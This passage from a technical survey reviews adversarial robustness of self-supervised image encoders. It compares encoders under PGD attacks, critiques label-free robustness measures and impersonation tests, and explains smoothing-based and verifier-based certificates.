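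The left side is the rise in expected cross-entropy loss when an attacker perturbs every image. On the right, $w_k$ is the head's weight vector for class $k$, and $r(x_i)$ is again the largest displacement of the representation within the budget. $C$ is an upper limit on the loss. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\rho$ over the choice of the $n$ images.

The proof has three steps:

1. As in the margin criterion, a displacement $\Delta$ can change the score of class $k$ by at most $\|w_k\|\,\|\Delta\|$.
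2. Cross-entropy rises by at most twice the largest change in any class score. The worst case is that the correct class loses that amount while the others gain it.
3. Averaging over the images gives the first term, and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, gives the second.

With 10,000 images and $\rho = 5\%$, the second term is only $0.014\,C$.

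Like the criterion, the theorem covers encoders from any kind of pretraining. It requires a linear head, a frozen encoder, and a sample of images drawn independently from the target dataset after the head is fixed. The loss must be bounded and must not change too quickly with the scores. With different constants, the bound also holds for some regression losses.

The bound is weak in practice. For the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the largest weight norm was 4.4 and the average displacement was 0.98, so the first term of the bound is $2 \times 4.4 \times 0.98 \approx 8.6$. Adding the clean loss of 0.82 gives a maximum loss of about 9.4 under attack. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a loss of 2.3, and PGD raised the actual loss only to 1.55.

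Even that weak guarantee isn't fully proven. The theorem needs the true maximum displacement, and Nern and colleagues estimated it with PGD, which may stop short of the maximum. The same applies to the margin criterion, for which they report these results:

| Encoder and budget | Target dataset | Clean | Robust | Images meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
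| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, the criterion accounts for at most a third of the images that survived PGD. It is most useful when the encoder is stable on the new images, as on Intel Image. The attacks on the two encoders used different budgets, so the 85.3% doesn't mean the ImageNet encoder is more robust.

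### Image size, data shift and finetuning

Much of the ImageNet encoder's low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 16%, comes from image size. Nern and colleagues had enlarged the images from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels. When they enlarged them only to 128 × 128, robust accuracy rose to 57%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. If the attack acts on the enlarged image, as their description suggests, the attacker can change four times as many values at the larger size, with the same limit on the change to each value. Researchers who test encoders on smaller images should therefore state how they resized them and whether they applied the attack before or after resizing.

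This improvement barely showed in the average displacement, which fell from 15.7 to 12.7. The share of images meeting the criterion rose from 0.1% to 0.2%.

To study more gradual changes in the data, Nern and colleagues added noise or blur to CIFAR-100 images and trained a new linear head on each version. With the strongest blur, clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.9% and robust accuracy from 46.8% to 35.5%, while the average displacement rose from 0.84 to 1.20. As in RoCL's transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell more than clean accuracy.

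The bound also suggests keeping the head's weights small, and penalising large weights did reduce the rise in loss, from 0.74 to 0.46 for the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. But a smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. For example, halving every weight and offset of a linear head brings the class scores closer together without changing any prediction on attacked or clean inputs. Comparing robust accuracy with and without the penalty would show whether it helps.

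Ordinary finetuning of the whole network on clean images gave mixed results. It reduced the CIFAR-100 encoder's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%, as Fan and colleagues would expect. But it raised the ImageNet encoder's robust accuracy from 15.8% to 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Training a linear head before finetuning raised these figures to 44.5% and 73.9%. The smaller budget of 1/255 probably matters, because a network can resist such small changes without resisting changes of 8/255. Finetuning may also have helped by adapting the encoder to enlarged images.

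### Ordinary self-supervised encoders on ImageNet

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, is the broadest comparison of encoders without adversarial training. They tested seven public self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive. BYOL and DINO train a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, SwAV groups images into clusters, and Barlow Twins and VICReg keep the network from giving every image the same output by reducing duplication among the representation's entries.

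The ImageNet test used 18 attacks that perturb each image separately and 16 that use one universal perturbation. The table gives the average accuracy over all 34 attacks and the accuracy under two of the PGD attacks, both with 40 steps. The paper lists the PGD budgets as 0.25 and 1, presumably in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean | Average of 34 attacks | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
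| MoCo v3 | 74.57% | 40.53% | 42.56% | 0.82% |
| BYOL | 74.57% | 38.94% | 39.82% | 0.50% |
| VICReg | 71.26% | 36.98% | 42.60% | 1.20% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20% | 36.48% | 42.60% | 1.19% |
| Supervised | 76.13% | 34.50% | 35.39% | 0.28% |
| DINO | 75.28% | 34.16% | 25.85% | 0.14% |
| SwAV | 75.27% | 32.56% | 26.73% | 0.14% |
| SimCLR | 68.90% | 32.10% | 26.79% | 0.20% |

Çağatan and colleagues claim a general advantage for self-supervised encoders on ImageNet, which holds for four of the seven averages. The other three are below the supervised encoder's average, by about nine points under PGD at 0.25/255. The differences among self-supervised methods are larger than any general difference between self-supervised and supervised training.

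These differences would not matter at the usual budget of 8/255. Even at 1/255, PGD leaves every encoder in the table with at most 1.2% accuracy, and a larger budget can only lower this. The Carlini and Wagner attack leaves at most 0.19%. The averages stay above 30% because they include many weak attacks, such as one that changes a single pixel and leaves the supervised encoder at 73.27%.

Architecture can matter more than the type of pretraining. Under PGD at 1/255, a larger DINO encoder (a vision transformer with about four times as many parameters as a ResNet-50) kept 8.36%, while the comparable MoCo v3 transformer kept 1.05%.

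### Whether contrastive encoders are more fragile

The results of Çağatan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues agree more than the first group suggests. Both groups tested public versions of BYOL and SimCLR and a supervised network on ImageNet. At 0.25/255, both found BYOL the most robust, followed by the supervised network and then SimCLR, although one study used AutoAttack and the other used PGD. Çağatan and colleagues nevertheless say their results contradict those of Gupta and colleagues, who found contrastive encoders more fragile than supervised ones and attributed this to false negatives.

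MoCo v3 is harder to reconcile with the earlier claim. It uses the same kind of contrastive loss as SimCLR, including negatives, yet has the highest average of the eight encoders. DINO has no negatives and does worse than the supervised network. So negatives alone don't determine how fragile an encoder is, although Gupta and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest negatives make encoders somewhat more fragile.

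Çağatan and colleagues looked for the source of MoCo v3's robustness by testing its predecessors. On average, attacks removed 71% of MoCo v1's accuracy, 52% of MoCo v2's and 46% of MoCo v3's. The researchers attribute MoCo v3's robustness to the projection head added in the second version, the prediction head and larger batches of the third, and the slowly updated copy of the encoder. The encoder copy is a doubtful explanation, because MoCo v1 already had one and was the most fragile of the three. Long training doesn't seem to explain MoCo v3's lead over supervised training, because the model still kept 38.06% under PGD at 0.25/255 after 100 epochs instead of 1,000.

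### Transferred classification

The same encoders also went through linear evaluation on smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10, flowers, cars and aircraft. Averaged over datasets and attacks, all seven self-supervised encoders had higher accuracy under attack than the supervised one, at 32.4% to 40.3% against 31.2%. Six of them had clean accuracies of 78.7% to 80.7%, compared with 74.6% for the supervised encoder, so part of the advantage comes from higher accuracy before the attack.

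Results on individual datasets can differ considerably from the average. Çağatan and colleagues report separate results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under a single-step attack at 0.25/255.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, finetuned | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.8% | 62.3% | 24.5% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR | 37.9% | 67.3% | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 33.0% | 72.0% | 19.3% | 62.6% |
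| SwAV | 19.4% | 79.9% | 11.1% | 54.6% |

With a linear head, the supervised encoder is more robust than all seven self-supervised ones on both datasets. After ordinary finetuning, the supervised encoder is the least robust on CIFAR-10, and SwAV moves from last place to first without any adversarial training. The attack is weak, so the scores are useful mainly as evidence of how easily the ranking changes.

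Across the eight encoders, accuracy loss under attack on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average accuracy loss after linear evaluation. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that an ImageNet test can predict robustness after linear transfer. That may hold for averages over many datasets and attacks, but it fails for CIFAR-10 under the single-step attack, where SimCLR has the second-highest accuracy of the eight despite having the lowest on ImageNet under the same attack.

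After finetuning, the correlation fell to 0.12 for attacks on individual images but was still 0.88 for universal perturbations, which apply the same change to many images. Finetuning seems to change the weaknesses that individual attacks exploit more than those that universal ones exploit.

### Segmentation and detection

Robustness can differ between tasks even when the images and the encoder stay the same. Nern and colleagues trained a small network to predict the orientation of simple shapes, then froze it and trained linear heads for scale, orientation and the two position coordinates. The largest displacement an attack can cause in the encoder's output is the same for all four tasks. But with an adversarially trained encoder, the rise in loss under attack, scaled by the size of the head's weights, was about five times as large for scale as for position. Adversarial training for orientation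 still reduced this scaled rise by a factor of at least 13 on every task.

Results are less encouraging on realistic vision tasks, as Kowalczuk and colleagues found when they tested DeACL on segmentation. Among ordinary encoders, Çağatan and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-supervised training in segmentation. They tested frozen encoders with DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation model, under seven attacks. On PASCAL VOC, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 74–78% to 17–21% for all eight encoders. The supervised encoder was lowest on that dataset but came third on Cityscapes.

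They suggest that the attacks mainly target the segmentation module, not the encoder, but their results can't establish this because every change to the pixels passes through the encoder first. Kowalczuk and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a single linear layer on top, so the collapse doesn't require a complex module.

The averages are similar partly because of the choice of attacks. On PASCAL VOC, two of the seven attacks leave less than 1% overlap for every encoder, and another lowers it by only a few points, so these three are of little use for comparing encoders. Under PGD, overlap ranges from 10.5% to 14.1%, which suggests that any real differences are small.

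In object detection, whether self-supervised encoders are more robust than supervised ones depends on the dataset. Çağatan and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with attacks designed to transfer between detectors. They measured average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. With frozen encoders on INRIA Person, a dataset of pedestrians, the supervised encoder's average precision under attack was 18.0%, in the middle of a range from 13.1% to 22.1%. On COCO, which has many kinds of object, the supervised encoder scored lowest, at 12.3%. SimCLR scored 12.8% and the other six scored between 16.3% and 18.8%, so most self-supervised encoders had an advantage.

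It is unclear how far to trust the detection averages, because a single attack can dominate them. One attack reduced precision on INRIA Person to 42.8% when the supervised encoder was frozen, and to 1.8% when it was trained along with the detector. Under the PGD version of the attack, every frozen encoder kept at least 74% precision, compared with about 88% on clean images. The PGD version was evidently far from the worst case, and none of the detection tests gives a tight upper bound on robustness.

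## Measures that need no labels

The robust accuracies discussed so far all require class labels, at least to train a task head and check its predictions. Petrov and Kwiatkowska score the encoder alone by attacking its representations and comparing the resulting displacements with the distances between representations of other, unlabelled images. These distances give a scale for judging whether a displacement is large, but their own check against a labelled task shows that an encoder can score well and still be easy to attack.

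### Six measures on a line

Petrov and Kwiatkowska use two attacks, neither of which uses a label or a task head. The untargeted attack is the embedding attack described earlier, in which PGD moves the representation of $x$ as far as possible, producing an image $\hat{x}$. The targeted attack brings the representation of $x_i$ as close as possible to $f(x_j)$, the representation of a second image $x_j$, producing an image $x_i^{\to j}$.

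Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, so its representations are points on a line. Photographs A, B, C and D lie at 0, 4, 5 and 10. An attack on A can move it as far as 3, and an attack on B can move it as close to A as 2.

The **universal quantile** is the share of pairs of clean images that lie no further apart than the attack moved $x$:

$$q(x) = \mathbb{P}_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x'')) \le d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))\big]$$

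Here $d$ is a distance between representations, usually Euclidean distance. The six distances between the photographs are 1, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10. The attack moved A by 3, and only one of the six is 3 or less, so A's universal quantile is 17%. A lower value means a more robust encoder.

The **relative quantile** is for targeted attacks. Despite its name, it is a ratio, the distance to the target after the attack divided by the distance before:

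$$\frac{d(f(x_i^{\to j}),\, f(x_j))}{d(f(x_i),\, f(x_j))}$$

An attack on A that targets B moves A from 0 to 3, which leaves a distance of 1 out of the original 4, or 25%. A higher percentage is better.

The **breakaway risk** is the probability that an attacked image ends up closer to some other random image than to its own clean version:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat{x}),f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))\big]$$

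At 3, the attacked A is 3 away from the clean A, 1 from B, 2 from C and 7 from D. Two of the three other photographs are closer than the clean A, so A contributes a value of 67% to the average. **Nearest-neighbour accuracy** is the share of attacked images for which no other image is closer than the clean original. A counts as a failure on this measure, and would even if only B were closer.

The **adversarial margin** compares two targeted attacks, one in each direction:

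$$\frac{d(f(x_i), f(x_j^{\to i})) - d(f(x_i), f(x_i^{\to j}))}{d(f(x_i), f(x_j))}$$

For A and B, the margin is (2 − 3)/4, or −25%. The attacks have moved the two photographs' representations past each other on the line, so if the encoder is continuous, some perturbation of A must have the same representation as some perturbation of B. The **overlap risk** is the probability that the margin is negative.

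In more than one dimension, a negative margin no longer proves that the two regions meet. Suppose A is at (0, 0) and B is at (4, 0), and the attacks move them to (2, 2) and (2, −1.5). The attacked B is then 2.5 from A's original position, while the attacked A is 2.83 from it, so the pair counts as an overlap even though the attacked images are 3.5 apart.

### When two images are almost the same

Breakaway risk, nearest-neighbour accuracy and overlap risk are based on the assumption that an image should always be more similar to its own perturbed copy than to any other image, because nobody can see the perturbation. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call this the self-similarity assumption.

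This assumption can fail for near-duplicate images. Two frames of a video may differ by no more than 5 of the 255 brightness steps at any pixel. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's smaller budget lets an attack change each pixel by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost 13 steps. If a pixel is 100 in the first frame and 105 in the second, an attack on the first frame can raise it to 112, which is 12 steps from its original value but only 7 from its value in the second frame. If the same happens at the other pixels, even an encoder that preserved pixel distances exactly would fail the test.

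Overlap risk has a worse problem with such a pair because an attacker can turn either frame into the other. The attacked second frame is then at distance zero from the original first frame, while the attacked first frame moves to the original position of the second. The margin is therefore −100% for any encoder that represents the two frames differently.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that such pairs are rare in a diverse dataset, and that nobody can define similarity between images without assuming something about the later task. The first point holds for breakaway and overlap risk, which average over random pairs. If every image in a set of 10,000 has one near-duplicate, the near-duplicates add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the breakaway risk. But they could reduce nearest-neighbour accuracy to zero, because one closer image is enough to cause a failure.

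Nearest-neighbour accuracy can give false alarms even when the images aren't near-duplicates. Suppose an encoder maps two cats to 0 and 0.2 and every dog to somewhere near 10. An attack that moves the first cat to 0.3 puts it closer to the second cat than to its own original, but any reasonable cat-and-dog classifier would still label it a cat. An encoder that groups each class tightly, as supervised contrastive learning aims to do, can therefore score badly on this measure even when attacks don't change the predicted class.

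### No ordinary encoder wins

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six public self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all based on ResNet-50. They attacked 1,000 images from PASS, a set of photographs without people. AMDIM learns by matching features from different views, and PixPro by matching individual pixels across views. "MoCo, patches" is a version of MoCo v2 that adds negatives with the image's texture but not its content. The quantiles below are medians at a budget of 0.05.

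| Encoder | Relative quantile, 50 steps | Universal quantile, 5 steps | Universal quantile, 50 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 27.42% | 98.70% | 99.90% | 0.120% | 92.48% |
| PixPro | 37.57% | 14.35% | 99.90% | 0.190% | 39.65% |
| AMDIM | 44.28% | 81.30% | 99.90% | 0.414% | 34.30% |
| SimCLR v2 | 36.38% | 43.65% | 99.90% | 0.039% | 45.61% |
| SimSiam | 28.13% | 72.55% | 99.90% | 0.146% | 40.72% |
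| MoCo, patches | 22.23% | 46.80% | 99.90% | 0.211% | 93.46% |
| MoCo v2 | 20.51% | 65.10% | 99.90% | 0.254% | 91.80% |

AMDIM is the most robust against targeted attacks and has the lowest overlap risk, but it also has the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times that of SimCLR v2. PixPro is by far the most robust under the short untargeted attack. Petrov and Kwiatkowska conclude that label-free robustness cannot be described by a single number and that testers should report several.

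AMDIM's lead also depends on the distance measure. When distance is measured as the largest change to any coordinate instead of the Euclidean distance, AMDIM's relative quantile after 50 steps is 24.2%, which ranks fifth of the seven.

They also take the wide spread between encoders, almost 81 points in one untargeted test, as evidence that the measures are informative. That spread comes from a 5-step attack and disappears with more steps. PixPro's universal quantile rises from 14.35% at 5 steps to 85.60% at 10 and 99.90% at 50, and at 50 steps all seven encoders have the same value.

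This is because the attack starts from random noise and each step changes a pixel value by 0.001, so five steps cover a tenth of the 0.05 budget. PixPro's low score means a very short attack makes little progress, which doesn't help a user whose attacker can take more steps.

Even 50 steps are too few, because a pixel value that starts at one edge of the budget needs 100 steps to reach the other, or 200 at the larger budget of 0.10. The targeted results also show that the attack stopped early. After 50 steps, all seven relative quantiles are slightly higher at 0.10 than at 0.05, and AMDIM's rises from 44.28% to 47.28%. A larger budget can only help an attacker, so the attack at 0.10 can't have found the best perturbation.

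Petrov and Kwiatkowska also tested MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Its overlap risk of 19.8% is the lowest of any ordinary encoder they tried. They write that it also has the lowest breakaway risk, but their table lists that risk as 0.238%, about six times the figure for SimCLR v2.

### A tiny risk and an accuracy of zero

All seven ordinary encoders have a nearest-neighbour accuracy between 0.00% and 0.10%, so almost every attacked image has a closer neighbour than its own original, even with a breakaway risk of only about 0.1%.

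The two results are consistent because breakaway risk is an average over all other images. With $N$ other images, the average number closer to the attacked image than its original is the risk times $N$. Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared each of the 1,000 attacked images with all other images in PASS. They don't state $N$, but another of their results gives a lower limit. One adversarially trained encoder had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 64.4%, so 35.6% of its attacked images had at least one closer neighbour, and the average number of closer neighbours was at least 0.356. Its breakaway risk rounds to 0.000%, so it is less than 0.0005%, and $N$ must be more than 0.356/0.000005, or about 71,000.

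With 71,000 comparison images, the supervised encoder's risk of 0.120% corresponds to about 85 closer images per attack, and SimCLR v2's 0.039% to about 28. Nearest-neighbour accuracy counts an attacked image as correct only if there are no closer images. This accuracy also depends on the size of the dataset, since adding images can raise but not lower the number of closer ones, so scores are comparable only on the same dataset.

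Breakaway risk can be low even when the attack moves a representation a very long way. Write $\Delta$ for the displacement and $v$ for the vector from the original to another image. The other image is closer after the attack if $\|\Delta - v\| < \|\Delta\|$, which simplifies to

$$\Delta^\top v > \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$$

An attack counts towards the breakaway risk only if it moves an image's representation towards another image's by more than half the distance between them. Suppose the representations of all clean images lie on the horizontal axis and an attack moves one of them straight up by 100. The moved representation is still closer to its original than to any other image, so the breakaway risk is zero, but a head that uses the vertical coordinate will probably fail.

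In the benchmark, Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated breakaway risk with a 25-step attack and found it was at most 0.414%. Yet by 30 steps, the median displacement in all seven encoders was larger than 99.9% of the distances between clean images. Most attacks apparently move representations into regions with few clean images, and such moves mostly do not count toward breakaway risk.

### Impersonating a dog

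Petrov and Kwiatkowska used impersonation attacks to test whether the measures predict anything about a real task. The attacker can download the encoder but has no access to the classifier built on it. To make a picture of a cat pass for a dog, the attacker takes any picture of a dog and runs the targeted attack on the cat picture, towards the dog picture's representation.

They paired cat photographs with dog photographs from Assira, a set of 25,000 images, using only those that a linear classifier on the same encoder labelled correctly. They attacked each pair in both directions and averaged the success rates.

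Before this test, they finetuned MoCo v2 for ten epochs with adversarial training that used no labels. They trained one version against the targeted attack, another against the untargeted attack, and a third against an attack that raises MoCo v2's own contrastive loss.

| Measure | MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on ImageNet | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
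| Relative quantile, 50 steps | 20.51% | 62.79% | 64.83% | 71.65% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | 99.90% | 75.35% | 30.35% | 3.40% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.00% | 17.00% | 35.60% | 64.40% |
| Overlap risk | 91.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Median adversarial margin | −16.50% | 61.54% | 67.50% | 76.00% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.20% | 18.91% | 15.67% | 15.20% |
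| Impersonation, 10 steps | 62.78% | 60.15% | 56.27% | 54.59% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.43% | 76.22% | 71.79% | 71.89% |

All the label-free measures improved a lot with finetuning. The ordinary SimCLR v2 encoder still has a breakaway risk of 0.039%, lower than the 0.049% in the table for a finetuned encoder, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska's statement that the worst finetuned encoder beats the best ordinary one on every measure isn't quite right.

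Impersonation became much harder for an attacker who takes only three steps. With 50 steps, however, the best of the three methods lowered the attacker's success rate by less than five percentage points, even though overlap risk had fallen from 91.80% to zero.

This is partly because the overlap test used a weak attack. It took ten steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.01 from its random starting point. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used 50 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.10 for their published examples of impersonation. If the success rates were measured with the same step size, three impersonation steps cover three times the distance of the whole overlap attack. An overlap risk of 0.00% may therefore be weak evidence about what an attacker can do with more steps.

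Overlap is also the wrong condition for this task, because an attack succeeds when it moves an image across the classifier's boundary, which may be far from the midpoint between two particular images. Suppose a cat image lies at 0 and a dog image at 10, and an attack can move each by up to 3. The attacked images stay at least 4 apart, and the margin is +40%. But if the classifier's boundary is at 2, the attack can still make the classifier label the cat as a dog.

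Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that successful 50-step attacks on the finetuned encoders distort the picture more, sometimes with features that resemble the target animal's, and that a human auditor could detect these distortions. But they didn't test whether people notice them, and many classifiers run without an auditor. The reply also conflicts with the self-similarity assumption, which requires perturbations to be invisible. The attack budgets of 0.05 and 0.10 are about 13/255 and 26/255, compared with the usual 8/255, so visible changes are not surprising.

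The same kind of finetuning lowered the overlap risk of MoCo v3, a transformer, from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, but it made impersonation attacks more successful. Their success rate rose from 90.2% to more than 95% at 50 steps, and from 21.0% to between 22.7% and 38.3% at 3 steps. Breakaway risk also rose, from 0.230% to as much as 0.406%. The distortions looked no more like the target animal than before, so the reply about human auditors doesn't apply. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that the learning rate was too low, although they had already raised it tenfold from the original training.

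The measures also fail to identify the safest ordinary encoder. After 50 steps, impersonation succeeded most often on AMDIM (91.0%), which has the best relative quantile of the seven ResNet-50 encoders, and least often on MoCo v2 (76.4%), which has the worst. The rank correlation between the relative quantile and the impersonation rate is 0.68, but it should be negative for a useful measure of robustness. Seven encoders are too few to establish that a better relative quantile goes with more successful impersonation, and the correlation is negative for very short attacks. Still, these results give no reason to choose an encoder for this task by its relative quantile.

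### Certificates from random noise

All of these measures depend on an attack, which may fail. A certificate instead gives a proven bound on what any attack within the budget can achieve. Petrov and Kwiatkowska use two kinds of certificate, both based on randomised smoothing. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the encoder's typical output.

The smoothed linear probe applies this to a classifier. It runs the encoder and a linear head on thousands of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then outputs the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if a share $p$ of noisy copies gets that class, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the share below

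$$p_\epsilon = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class can't change while this share exceeds one half, so the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 99\%$, it is 0.58.

Adversarial finetuning of MoCo v2 raised the average certified radius from about 0.56 to between 0.73 and 0.78. At a radius of 0.935, the share of images with a correct and certified prediction tripled. That radius is close to the test's limit of 0.95, which sampling error imposes even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class. The test covered only 200 images. The average radius counts only the correctly classified ones, so it doesn't penalise the finetuned encoders for their lower clean accuracy.

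The smoothed probe needs labels to train the head and check its answers. A certificate for the representation itself comes from Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, who extended randomised smoothing to networks whose output is not a class. For an image $x$ and an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon_1$, their method works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on, say, 10,000 noisy copies of $x$.
2. Find a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. Its centre, $\hat{f}(x)$, is the smoothed representation. In practice, the method picks the sampled representation with the smallest median distance to the others.
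3. Run the encoder on a larger set of new noisy copies and find the radius $\hat{R}$ around $\hat{f}(x)$ that contains a share $p$ of them, where
$$p = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta) + \epsilon_1/\sigma\big)$$
plus a small allowance for sampling error. Here $\Delta$ is a safety margin, usually 0.05.
4. Report $3\hat{R}$ as the furthest that any perturbation within the budget can move the smoothed representation.

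The ball in step 3 must hold 87% of the noisy representations for $\epsilon_1 = \sigma$, and 98% for $\epsilon_1 = 2\sigma$, so that it still holds more than half of them after any allowed perturbation of $x$. The smallest ball around the attacked image's representations also holds at least half, so the two balls must share a point. By the triangle inequality, their centres are at most $2\hat{R}$ apart. The factor rises from 2 to 3 because step 2 only approximates the centre. With Kumar and Goldstein's settings, the guarantee holds with 99% probability.

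The proof does not require labels, a head or an attack. It also provides the proven limit on displacement that Nern and colleagues' margin criterion lacked. A linear head trained on smoothed representations is provably safe on an image if its boundary is more than $3\hat{R}$ away.

But the guarantee covers $\hat{f}$, not the encoder $f$ that users download. To benefit from it, users would have to run the encoder thousands of times for every image. Certifying one example took Kumar and Goldstein between one and three minutes on a single graphics card. They tested face detection, image generation and image reconstruction, but no contrastive encoder. Contrastive methods usually use cosine distance, for which the triangle inequality holds only in a weaker form, so the factor of 3 becomes 10.

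Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied the method to MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 and reported the certified radii as universal quantiles, so that encoders with different scales can be compared. Adversarial finetuning improved the certificates for both encoders, but for MoCo v3, more impersonations also succeeded.

This is less contradictory than it looks because the budgets differ in size. With their noise level of 0.25, 100,000 copies and $\Delta = 0.05$, center smoothing can't certify $\ell_2$ perturbations larger than about 0.61. ImageNet networks usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, so changing each value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 12. For images of this size, the certificates cover maximum-norm attacks only up to about 0.4/255, and the impersonation examples used a budget more than 60 times as large.

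Smoothing also works for graphs. In *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues certify encoders by randomly removing edges instead of adding Gaussian noise. They report a proof that the certified robustness carries over to downstream tasks.

### Certificates for pairs of images

In *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, Wang and Liu (2022) certify the encoder $f$ itself in the maximum norm, without noise. They object to robust accuracy because it depends on the attack, the labels and the downstream task. Their framework, RVCL, applies the comparison behind breakaway risk to one pair of images at a time.

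Take an image $x^+$ and a negative $x^-$. The encoder passes at budget $\epsilon$ if every perturbed version of $x^+$ within the budget still has a higher cosine similarity to $x^+$ than to $x^-$. For a perturbed version $x$, this is the same as requiring

$$\left(\frac{f(x^+)}{\|f(x^+)\|} - \frac{f(x^-)}{\|f(x^-)\|}\right)^{\!\top} f(x) > 0$$

If the two clean representations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the bracket is (1, −1). An attack that moves the first representation to (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.2 and fails, while one that moves it to (0.6, 0.8) scores −0.2 and succeeds.

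The bracket is fixed once the tester has chosen the pair, so it acts like one more linear layer on the encoder. Software that verifies classifiers can then handle the problem. One such verifier, CROWN, replaces each nonlinear unit with linear upper and lower bounds and computes the lowest score these bounds permit. If that score is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed. RVCL repeats this for different budgets to find the largest one for which the lowest score stays positive, called the certified radius, and averages this radius over images and negatives.

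Wang and Liu trained encoders with RoCL at several budgets and computed average certified radii on 100 test images, with ten negatives for each. Encoders trained against stronger attacks had larger label-free radii, and linear heads on them had higher robust accuracy. Unlike the impersonation results, these results are evidence that a label-free measure can rank encoders correctly. But the encoders in each comparison differed only in training budget, so the test was much easier than ranking encoders from different methods.

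Wang and Liu also present a theorem that the label-free robust radius for a pair is at least as large as the downstream classifier's radius. Even if this always held, the label-free radius would only be an upper limit, so a high value would not guarantee that the classifier is robust. On CIFAR-10, the average label-free radius was about ten times the labelled one. For one encoder, most images had label-free radii near 0.07, or 18/255. If the same ratio applies to that encoder, the labelled radius would be only about 2/255.

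Averaging over random negatives may explain part of this gap. The nearest boundary matters most for a classifier, but ten random negatives will rarely include the image's closest neighbours. Breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy differ for the same reason.

The theorem also depends on a statistical model of the distances between images, and it doesn't hold for every linear head. In the example above, a head that outputs "positive" when the first coordinate exceeds 0.2 classifies both clean images correctly. An attack that moves the first image to (0.4, 0.6) makes it more similar to the negative but doesn't change the head's output. For that pair, the classifier is more robust than the label-free comparison suggests.

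RVCL's results depend on a verifier rather than an attack. In one test on handwritten digits, with negatives made by a strong attack on the image itself, the encoder withstood PGD at a budget of 0.3 on all 100 test images. CROWN proved only 3 of them safe. A version of β-CROWN proved 85 safe but takes about 300 times as long, so Wang and Liu use CROWN for their average radii. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the encoder is fragile or that the bounds are loose.

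Loose bounds are the main obstacle to using RVCL on current encoders. The largest encoder Wang and Liu tested has two convolutional layers and, in its widest version, about two million parameters, compared with about eleven million for a ResNet-18. *RVCL* (Wang and Liu, 2023) adds a probabilistic version of the verification problem to the deterministic one.

### Label-free evaluation in 2025 and 2026

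More recent work often trains encoders without labels but still uses labels to test them. *LORE* (2025) finetunes image encoders adversarially without labels, then reports robustness and accuracy on clean data. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* reports robust accuracies and an attack success rate, the share of attacked images whose predicted class differs from the prediction on the clean image. Computing this rate doesn't require the true classes of the test images, but it does require a classifier trained on labels.

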